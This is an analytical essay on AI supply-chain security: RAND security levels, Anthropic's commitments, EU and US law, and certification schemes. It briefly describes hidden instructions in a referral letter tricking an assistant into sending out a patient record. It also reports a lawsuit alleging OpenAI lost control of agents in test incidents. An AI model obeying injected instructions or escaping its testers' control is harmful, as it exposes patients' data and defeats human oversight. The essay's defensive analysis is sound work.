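Even a perfect enclave would leave some valuable secrets exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques that make AI systems better. These techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories. A short conversation can be enough to pass one on, and a bandwidth limit would not prevent that. RAND thought most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at its lower levels, but that does not imply they have reached the higher ones.

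### Anthropic and its cloud providers

Anthropic's public commitments show how an AI company can define the attackers it defends against. The company uses its own AI Safety Levels (ASLs), so its ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how it adopted ASL-3, which includes security for weights, when it released Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the new version commits the company to at least ASL-3 protections for models that reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. But some earlier promises became recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic will try to promote but does not commit to following alone. The policy has no threshold for AI's hacking abilities, though a rud.is blog post, *Anthropic's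 August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds that concern about them drove changes throughout the company's risk report, including its appendix on weight security.

The LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a lab's weights are at most as secure as the cloud providers that host its models. The author read Anthropic's commitments as a promise to withstand corporate espionage teams at those providers, and thought the company probably could not. Someone replying from Anthropic's side said its policy put this threat out of scope, and doubted that any provider had a team for stealing from its partners with executives' approval, at least until AI became far more capable.

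That doubt is reasonable today, because a cloud company caught stealing from a customer could lose many others. But the exclusion is similar to the chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks, because Anthropic assumes that its host will not attack it and cannot control whether the host does. The assumption also becomes riskier as the weights become more valuable.

RAND's higher security levels make it harder for a lab to use a cloud provider. At SL4, the lab's hardware needs at least a room of its own, and RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet the level's isolation requirements, though a specially arranged service might. Under the SL5 draft, a provider's technician would need either the lab's highest clearance or a constant escort. A lab could still use someone else's building, but the provider would have to follow the lab's rules there.

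### What one owner can fix, and what it costs

A single owner can close gaps between suppliers. If a chip maker excludes physical attacks, the lab can see that its guards and tamper-resistant hardware have to stop them, because it sets the requirements for both. The hospital may never see the chip maker's document that states this exclusion, and the guards work for a cloud provider with which the hospital has no contract.

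Ownership still doesn't let the lab inspect everything inside a chip or make a manufacturer redesign one. Buying tens of thousands of GPUs may give a company some influence over the next generation, which an integrator renting half a GPU doesn't have. The draft doesn't estimate its total cost, but a firm that sells assistants to hospitals plainly couldn't afford shielded buildings, continuous vetting and custom hardware. The firm's cloud provider may find more realistic guidance in NIST's draft SP 800-239, which offers basic recommendations for AI data centres, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

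The approach also protects the wrong asset for the hospital. The hospital's assistant has to communicate with doctors and the record system, so it can't run on an isolated research network. A bandwidth limit would do little to protect the integrator's weights, because a thief could download the original public model and steal only the changes made by fine-tuning, which may be far smaller than the whole model.

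The integrator could still use a limit to protect against bulk theft of patient records. Suppose 500 doctors each receive ten pages a day from the assistant, at 3 kilobytes a page. That is 15 megabytes, so a limit of 30 megabytes a day would leave plenty of room. If the hospital held 500,000 records of 200 kilobytes each, stealing them all through this connection would take about nine years, or just under two if the thief compressed them fivefold. But a single patient's record would use less than 1% of the daily limit, so instructions hidden in a referral letter could still trick the assistant into sending it out.

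## What the law requires of each supplier, and what a certificate shows

Most of the hospital's protection so far has depended on what its suppliers chose to promise. A cloud provider can decline every recommendation in ETSI's platform specification, and no chip maker has to build for the SL5 draft. In the European Union, however, several laws bind these firms regardless of what they have promised. Each law covers a different part of the chain, and some are not yet fully in effect.

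### Which EU laws bind which firms

| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, and their suppliers | Making the system resilient; agreeing in writing what suppliers will provide | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable models | Protecting the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025 |
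| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software products | Reporting exploited flaws; later, secure design and updates | 11 September 2026 for reports; 11 December 2027 for most of the rest |
| NIS2 Directive | Cloud and data-centre operators, hospitals and other important organisations, mostly above a certain size | Managing security risks; reporting significant incidents | National laws, due in October 2024 |
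| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers of products and components | Compensating people whom a defective product injures | Products first supplied after 9 December 2026 |

The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act are regulations, which apply directly in every EU member state. NIS2 and the Product Liability Directive bind companies only through national laws, so the details can differ between countries. Several countries missed the deadline for passing their NIS2 laws.

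The dates in the first row come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and the rules for products by a year, because the supporting standards and the national authorities were late.

### When the assistant counts as high-risk

Articles 15 and 25 mainly concern high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples. It can also be high-risk because it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs an outside safety assessment under other EU laws, as many medical devices do.

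An assistant that only summarises records and drafts letters probably falls into neither group. If the integrator also markets it as a tool that suggests doses, it probably becomes a medical device and a high-risk system. The legal requirements therefore depend heavily on how the integrator describes the product. The same model on the same GPU could be subject to detailed security requirements in one hospital and few in another.

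A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. One lawful sale of a given type and model also exempts later copies, so an integrator could sell the assistant to one clinic in July 2028 and keep selling it unchanged for years. The exemption may not last long for a product that needs regular retraining. Systems meant for public authorities, which may well include public hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

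The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the law's security requirements. A high-risk system must resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider must take measures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs and attacks on confidentiality. The system must also be "as resilient as possible" to faults, including those in the environment where it operates. A rented GPU is part of that environment, so the integrator cannot treat a bit flip as solely the cloud provider's responsibility.

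The article sets no measurable threshold for resilience. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) conclude in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the article requires resilience against disruptions to performance, but also identify legal shortcomings in the provisions. Harmonised standards should eventually supply the engineering detail. Until they do, an integrator has to judge what an authority would accept.

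### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) is the AI Act's main rule on dealings between firms in the supply chain. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service or component for that system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. For the hospital's assistant, these third parties would include the cloud provider. Read literally, the rule might also cover the chip maker, although the integrator has never dealt with that company.

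The Omnibus made breaches of this rule punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The limit is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small companies, so a small integrator with a turnover of €10 million could be fined up to €300,000. Its cloud provider may not be subject to the fine, which applies to "providers and operators". The AI Act's definition of an operator includes providers, deployers, importers and distributors, but not firms that only supply components. If so, the integrator would bear the penalty for an agreement that its cloud provider, which has more bargaining power, refused to sign.

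Free and open-source tools, services and components are exempt, so the integrator needs no written agreement with the volunteers behind a Python package. The European Commission's *Recital 89* page explains that their developers should be encouraged to publish documentation such as model cards instead. General-purpose AI models are not exempt, even under an open licence. If the hospital's open-weight model is a general-purpose model, the integrator and the publisher need a written agreement.

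That could be hard to arrange, because a publisher may have thousands of users it has never heard of. Article 53(2), which Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists among the open-source exemptions, frees publishers of open models from the general duty to document them for firms that build on them, unless the model is among the most capable. A publisher may therefore have no general duty to provide integrators with documentation, yet still have to agree with each high-risk integrator on the documentation it needs. A standard agreement attached to the licence might satisfy both rules, but few licences promise any technical help.

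Under the Commission's guidelines, a firm that modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of a model provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power that went into the original training. Lightly fine-tuning a large model on medical text uses far less. The law firm Orrick infers in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) that below the threshold, unless the modified model goes on sale under the other firm's name, the original provider stays responsible even for changes it did not make. Orrick warns that perhaps nobody would then update the model's documentation. In the hospital's case, this gap closes only if the assistant is high-risk, because the integrator then has to document the whole system.

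The hospital can take on the integrator's duties by accident. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a deployer counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system or substantially modifies it. If the hospital only adds its name, a contract can leave the duties with the integrator, but the article gives no such option for a substantial modification.

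If one firm turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one, the original supplier has to help. The Omnibus specifies that the supplier must hand over technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. ETSI only recommends passing on most of this material. But a supplier avoids the duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which it can do with a sentence in its terms of use.

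### The most capable models

Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Providers must test these models, report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). Until a harmonised standard exists, they can rely on an approved code of practice to show compliance.

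The model's provider must protect the infrastructure, even if a cloud company owns the building. Anthropic's policy does not cover deliberate espionage by its cloud hosts, but Article 55 contains no such exclusion. Because the article requires "adequate" protection, a provider could still argue that some threats are too unlikely to plan for.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research or development that are not yet on the market. In the Hugging Face break-in, Article 55 therefore probably did not directly cover the unreleased research model in OpenAI's test.

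### Products, cloud services and the copy in the basement

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network, including GPUs, their drivers and virtualisation software. From December 2027, their makers must assess cybersecurity risks, design products accordingly and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

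The risk assessment must cover the environment in which customers will foreseeably use the product. Chip makers habitually call physical attacks "out of scope", and this requirement could make that harder to justify. A maker that advertises a chip for use in other people's data centres will have to explain in its technical file why it has left such attacks out. Authorities can demand that file, but the integrator has no right to see it.

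Two of the duties fill gaps in ETSI's standards:

- **Care in choosing components.** A manufacturer must check that components from other firms do not compromise its product. This includes free open-source components whose developers the Act does not bind.
- **Reporting flaws upstream.** A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains it. If the manufacturer has written a fix, it must share that too.

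ETSI's required warnings pass only down the supply chain, so the second duty is an improvement. But neither duty applies before December 2027. For now, manufacturers only have to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the timetable: an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, fuller information within 72 hours, and a final report on a vulnerability within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go through one website to national incident response teams and to ENISA. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reported in September that the website was running.

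A vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Researchers who compromise their own GPU, as the GPUThor team did, do not trigger a report. This keeps the authorities' workload manageable, but a well-documented flaw can stay outside the 24-hour reporting system until somebody uses it to do harm.

Open-source projects have lighter duties. Software that nobody monetises is outside the main rules, and a site that only hosts other people's packages does not count as their supplier. Foundations that support commercially important projects have some duties but face no fines. It is unclear whether the Act covers a firm that sells only model weights, because the Act defines software as "computer code". ETSI's two conflicting definitions of a model do not settle the question.

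The Act does not apply to cloud services that a product's manufacturer neither designed nor had someone else design. NIS2 covers these services, including rented infrastructure, managed platforms and software as a service, if the provider is at least medium-sized. The provider must manage risks to its own services, including risks from suppliers, and report significant incidents on a timetable similar to the Act's, with a first warning within 24 hours. NIS2 does not require attestation or specify how to divide a GPU between tenants.

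The hospital's assistant could therefore come under different laws depending on where it runs. If doctors use it through a web browser, it is probably a cloud service under NIS2. If the integrator installs a copy on the basement server, that copy is a software product under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the assistant is a medical device, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply to it, wherever it runs.

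A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, and whose declaration of conformity demonstrates the necessary protection, is deemed to meet the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The Omnibus added this rule to the AI Act to make it easier to find. Because the Cyber Resilience Act excludes medical devices, an integrator can use the rule for a hiring tool but not for a medical device.

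### Who has to pay when a product injures someone

The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. An injured person needs to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect harmed them, not that the manufacturer was careless. The previous directive dates from 1985, and lawyers long disputed whether it covered software.

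The maker of a defective component can be liable as well as the maker of the finished product. A digital service can count as a component if the product needs it to perform one of its functions, so a cloud service might qualify. Manufacturers cannot exclude their liability to the injured person by contract, or reduce it because a hacker exploited the defect.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that people do not use for work. It does not cover the disclosure alone of a patient's record, for which the patient must rely on data-protection law. It also excludes free open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for the result.

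### A wrong dose

Suppose it is 2029 and all these rules apply as they now stand. The integrator sells the assistant as a medical device because it suggests doses. An attacker rents the other half of the GPU and uses a flaw in its driver to change the model's weights in memory. The assistant writes 50 milligrams instead of 5 in a discharge letter, the doctor misses the error, and the patient becomes seriously ill.

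| Firm | What it must report | What it must repair | Can the patient sue it under the directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | The exploited flaw, with a first warning within 24 hours | The driver, while its support period lasts | Yes, as maker of a defective component |
| Cloud provider | A significant incident, with a first warning within 24 hours | Its own service, which includes installing the new driver | Possibly, if its service counts as a component |
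| Integrator | A serious incident with a medical device, within 10 or 15 days depending on the harm | The assistant, or it must withdraw it | Yes, as manufacturer |
| Model's publisher | Probably nothing | Nothing, since the original model has no fault | Probably not |
| Hospital | A serious incident, to the integrator and then the authorities | Nothing in the software, but it can stop using the assistant | No, but national negligence law may apply |

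The reports depend on each firm knowing what happened. The hospital sees a wrong dose, and the integrator finds that the model file on disk still matches its signature. The cloud provider may see nothing unusual. Under the Commission's detailed rules for cloud providers, considerable damage to a person's health makes an incident significant, but the provider will not learn about the patient unless somebody tells it. The chip maker's 24 hours start only when it becomes aware that an attacker has used the flaw.

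The AI Act requires the hospital to inform the integrator of a serious incident immediately, but the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report flaws upstream does not bind the integrator, because its product is a medical device. An integrator that wants an answer will surely contact the cloud provider anyway, but whether the provider must share its logs depends on their written agreement. The integrator reports to the medical-device authority, while the chip maker reports to a cybersecurity team. None of these reporting rules requires the firms to produce a joint account of the cause.

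Fixing the flaw could take longer than reporting it. The chip maker can release a new driver, but if the flaw is in the hardware, it may have to withdraw or recall the product. Until the flaw is fixed, the cloud provider has to judge whether renting out the affected GPUs is an acceptable risk. The integrator can move the assistant to another type of machine or switch it off without waiting for either of them.

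The patient would most likely sue the integrator first, because the wrong dose came from its product. Each liable manufacturer is responsible for the whole loss, so she does not have to work out their shares. She can also sue the chip maker, although neither she nor the hospital has a contract with it. This matters if the integrator is a small firm that cannot pay.

Her hardest task is proving the cause, because the altered weights may have been lost when the machine restarted. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. If the integrator broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court will presume that the product was defective. A breach of Article 15 could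 therefore leave the integrator liable for damages as well as a fine.

If the assistant only drafted letters and was not high-risk, the patient could still sue, but Articles 15 and 25(4) would not apply. The AI Act would not require the integrator to make the assistant withstand faults in the GPU, or the cloud provider to agree on what help it would give.

### The United States

The United States relies more on voluntary guidance, purchasing rules and the courts. NIST published a preliminary draft of a cybersecurity profile for AI in December 2025. The draft applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to protecting AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. NIST's control overlays go into more detail, specifying individual safeguards. A private company can ignore both the profile and the overlays unless a customer or a regulator requires them.

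The federal government is one such customer. In the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a security framework for the AI it buys and to write the requirements into contracts. Defence contracts often require a supplier to pass security clauses on to its subcontractors, so the clauses can reach firms that never deal with the government directly. A hospital's integrator would benefit only if its cloud provider applied the same protections to every customer.

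Courts usually become involved after something has gone wrong. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly.

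The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. In the nuisance claim, the state argues that how OpenAI develops models endangers the public and critical infrastructure. Bonta wants the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged practices.

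OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). Much will depend on that claim, because other labs' similar problems suggest both that OpenAI was not unusually careless and that it had reason to expect trouble.

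Civil penalties under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on what the court counts as a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible amount for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled customers, they would total $5 billion. The orders to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than either sum.

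In a case like this, public nuisance has an advantage over the EU's approach because it does not depend on whether the model is on the market or whether the victim was a customer. But OpenAI could not have looked up in advance which sandbox or alarm would satisfy it. A judgment may supply some of that detail, though probably years after the event.

Product liability for software is less settled in the United States than in the EU, whose directive already treats software as a product. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over other alleged harms, including risks to children, and two of its ten counts are for product liability. As The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* explains, the consequences could be large if a court treats ChatGPT as a product.

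### Certificates for AI security

A company subject to these rules would like a certificate proving that it has complied. Several certification schemes exist or are in preparation, and they assess different things.

| Scheme | What it assesses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ETSI TS 104 216 | Whether a model or system meets ETSI's baseline standard | In development in January 2026 |
| European harmonised standard on AI cybersecurity | Whether a high-risk system meets the cybersecurity part of Article 15 | Drafting delayed |
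| EUCC, the EU's product scheme | ICT products, using Common Criteria | In use since February 2025 |
| EUCS, the planned EU cloud scheme | Cloud services | First draft in 2020, then years of delay |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | An organisation's controls for AI | In use since 2025 |

The ETSI document is the closest match to the hospital's needs because it would give assessors a common way to check whether developers and system operators meet their duties. It would not cover the platform specification, which still has no assessment method of its own.

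CEN and CENELEC, the other two European standards organisations, have been drafting the cybersecurity standard for high-risk AI at the Commission's request. Work on the EU's cloud scheme stalled over whether the strictest level should require protection from foreign governments' laws, a dispute that had little to do with AI.

STAR for AI has two levels. At the first, a supplier publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the AI Controls Matrix. The second adds an outside auditor's certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how an organisation manages its AI. Neither level involves attacking the supplier's product to test its protections.

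The AI Act has its own conformity assessment for high-risk systems. Most providers of systems with listed uses may assess their own systems, so the resulting document is their own declaration. Medical devices follow their existing procedure, which usually involves a notified body, an outside assessor that a government has designated. The Omnibus lets notified bodies for medical devices assess the AI requirements too, as long as they apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028. This avoids a shortage of assessors, but a body with long experience of assessing medical devices may not know how to test a language model.

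### Does ETSI's standard prove legal compliance?

A company that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence to the contrary. The presumption applies only if the Commission has requested the standard and the EU has listed it in its Official Journal for the law in question.

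EN 304 223, ETSI's standard for models and systems, does not appear to meet those conditions. It is a European Standard, which is not the same as a harmonised standard, and the Estonian standards body's catalogue lists no EU directive or regulation for it. An integrator that meets every mandatory requirement in the standard therefore still has to show separately that it complies with Article 15.

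The AI Standards Hub expects the standard to help firms set requirements for suppliers and produce evidence for audits. The standard may also influence contracts under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, which must reflect the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A cloud provider would find it awkward to argue that a published European Standard is unreasonable. According to Cadzow's *Polish presidency AI workshop* (2025), ETSI has also compared its work with the Act's needs to find gaps.

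### Does any scheme examine the joins?

None of the AI schemes in the table is designed to test whether one supplier's guarantees satisfy the next supplier's assumptions. EUCC comes closest for a single link between two suppliers, because it can use the composite evaluation method developed for smartcards under Common Criteria. Nobody has extended that method to a model running on a rented GPU.

The AI Act's assessment covers more of the chain because it concerns the finished system and includes faults in the system's environment. A notified body examining the dose-suggesting assistant could ask how the integrator knows that other tenants cannot alter the weights. The integrator would need evidence from the cloud provider to answer, and the written agreement might give the integrator a right to it. Such an examination is the closest thing in EU law to checking that guarantee G1 implies assumption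 A2.

The assessment is still not a real test of security. The agreement has to cover information, access and assistance, but it does not have to include a security guarantee. It could require the provider to disclose that its administrators can read tenants' memory, leaving the integrator to solve the problem alone. The assessment also goes out of date, as any audit does, when the cloud provider changes the driver. Nobody has to carry it out if the assistant is not high-risk.

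### Binding rules for platforms, or contracts?

One answer is to write platform security into law. A small integrator has little power over a large cloud provider, and a legal duty to sign an agreement helps it little if the provider writes the terms. Thousands of customers also rely on the same machines, so requiring a protection once by law takes less work than having each customer negotiate and check it. Patients and companies such as Hugging Face also have an interest in such rules, because a failure can harm them even when they have no contract through which to prevent it.

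The Cyber Resilience Act and NIS2 already bind many platform suppliers, but AI platforms may need more specific requirements. Neither law expressly requires a provider to clear GPU memory between tenants, shut administrators out or offer attestation.

However, technical rules can become outdated quickly. If a law had required error correction after GPUHammer, GPUThor would have made it partly obsolete the following year. The AI Act's timetable slipped because the standards were not ready. Needs also differ, since a hospital's single-tenant server does not have to keep different customers' workloads separate.

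Contracts can reflect such differences. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, says real AI supply chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the AI Act defines. A fixed list of duties could give a task to the wrong firm, as ETSI does when it describes a cloud provider as a system operator. The AI Office may also recommend voluntary model terms for contracts, according to *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*. These would help small integrators that cannot afford specialist lawyers, if large suppliers agreed to use them.

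The case for contracts is strong when customers can see what they are buying and can choose something else. An integrator can compare the prices of a whole GPU and half of one, and decide whether confidential computing is worth the extra cost. But competition is unlikely to improve what the integrator cannot see, such as whether the provider clears memory between customers, whether a technician has opened the server, or which known flaws the provider has left unpatched.

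A short set of binding duties would therefore be better than either a detailed technical code or contracts alone. Cloud providers would have to clear memory between tenants, disclose which of ETSI's recommendations they follow, and promptly tell affected customers about unpatched flaws and physical access to their machines. Standards and contracts could still govern how providers divide a GPU or correct its memory errors. A provider could still sell cheap time-sharing, but the integrator would know what it was buying before it put patient records on the machine.
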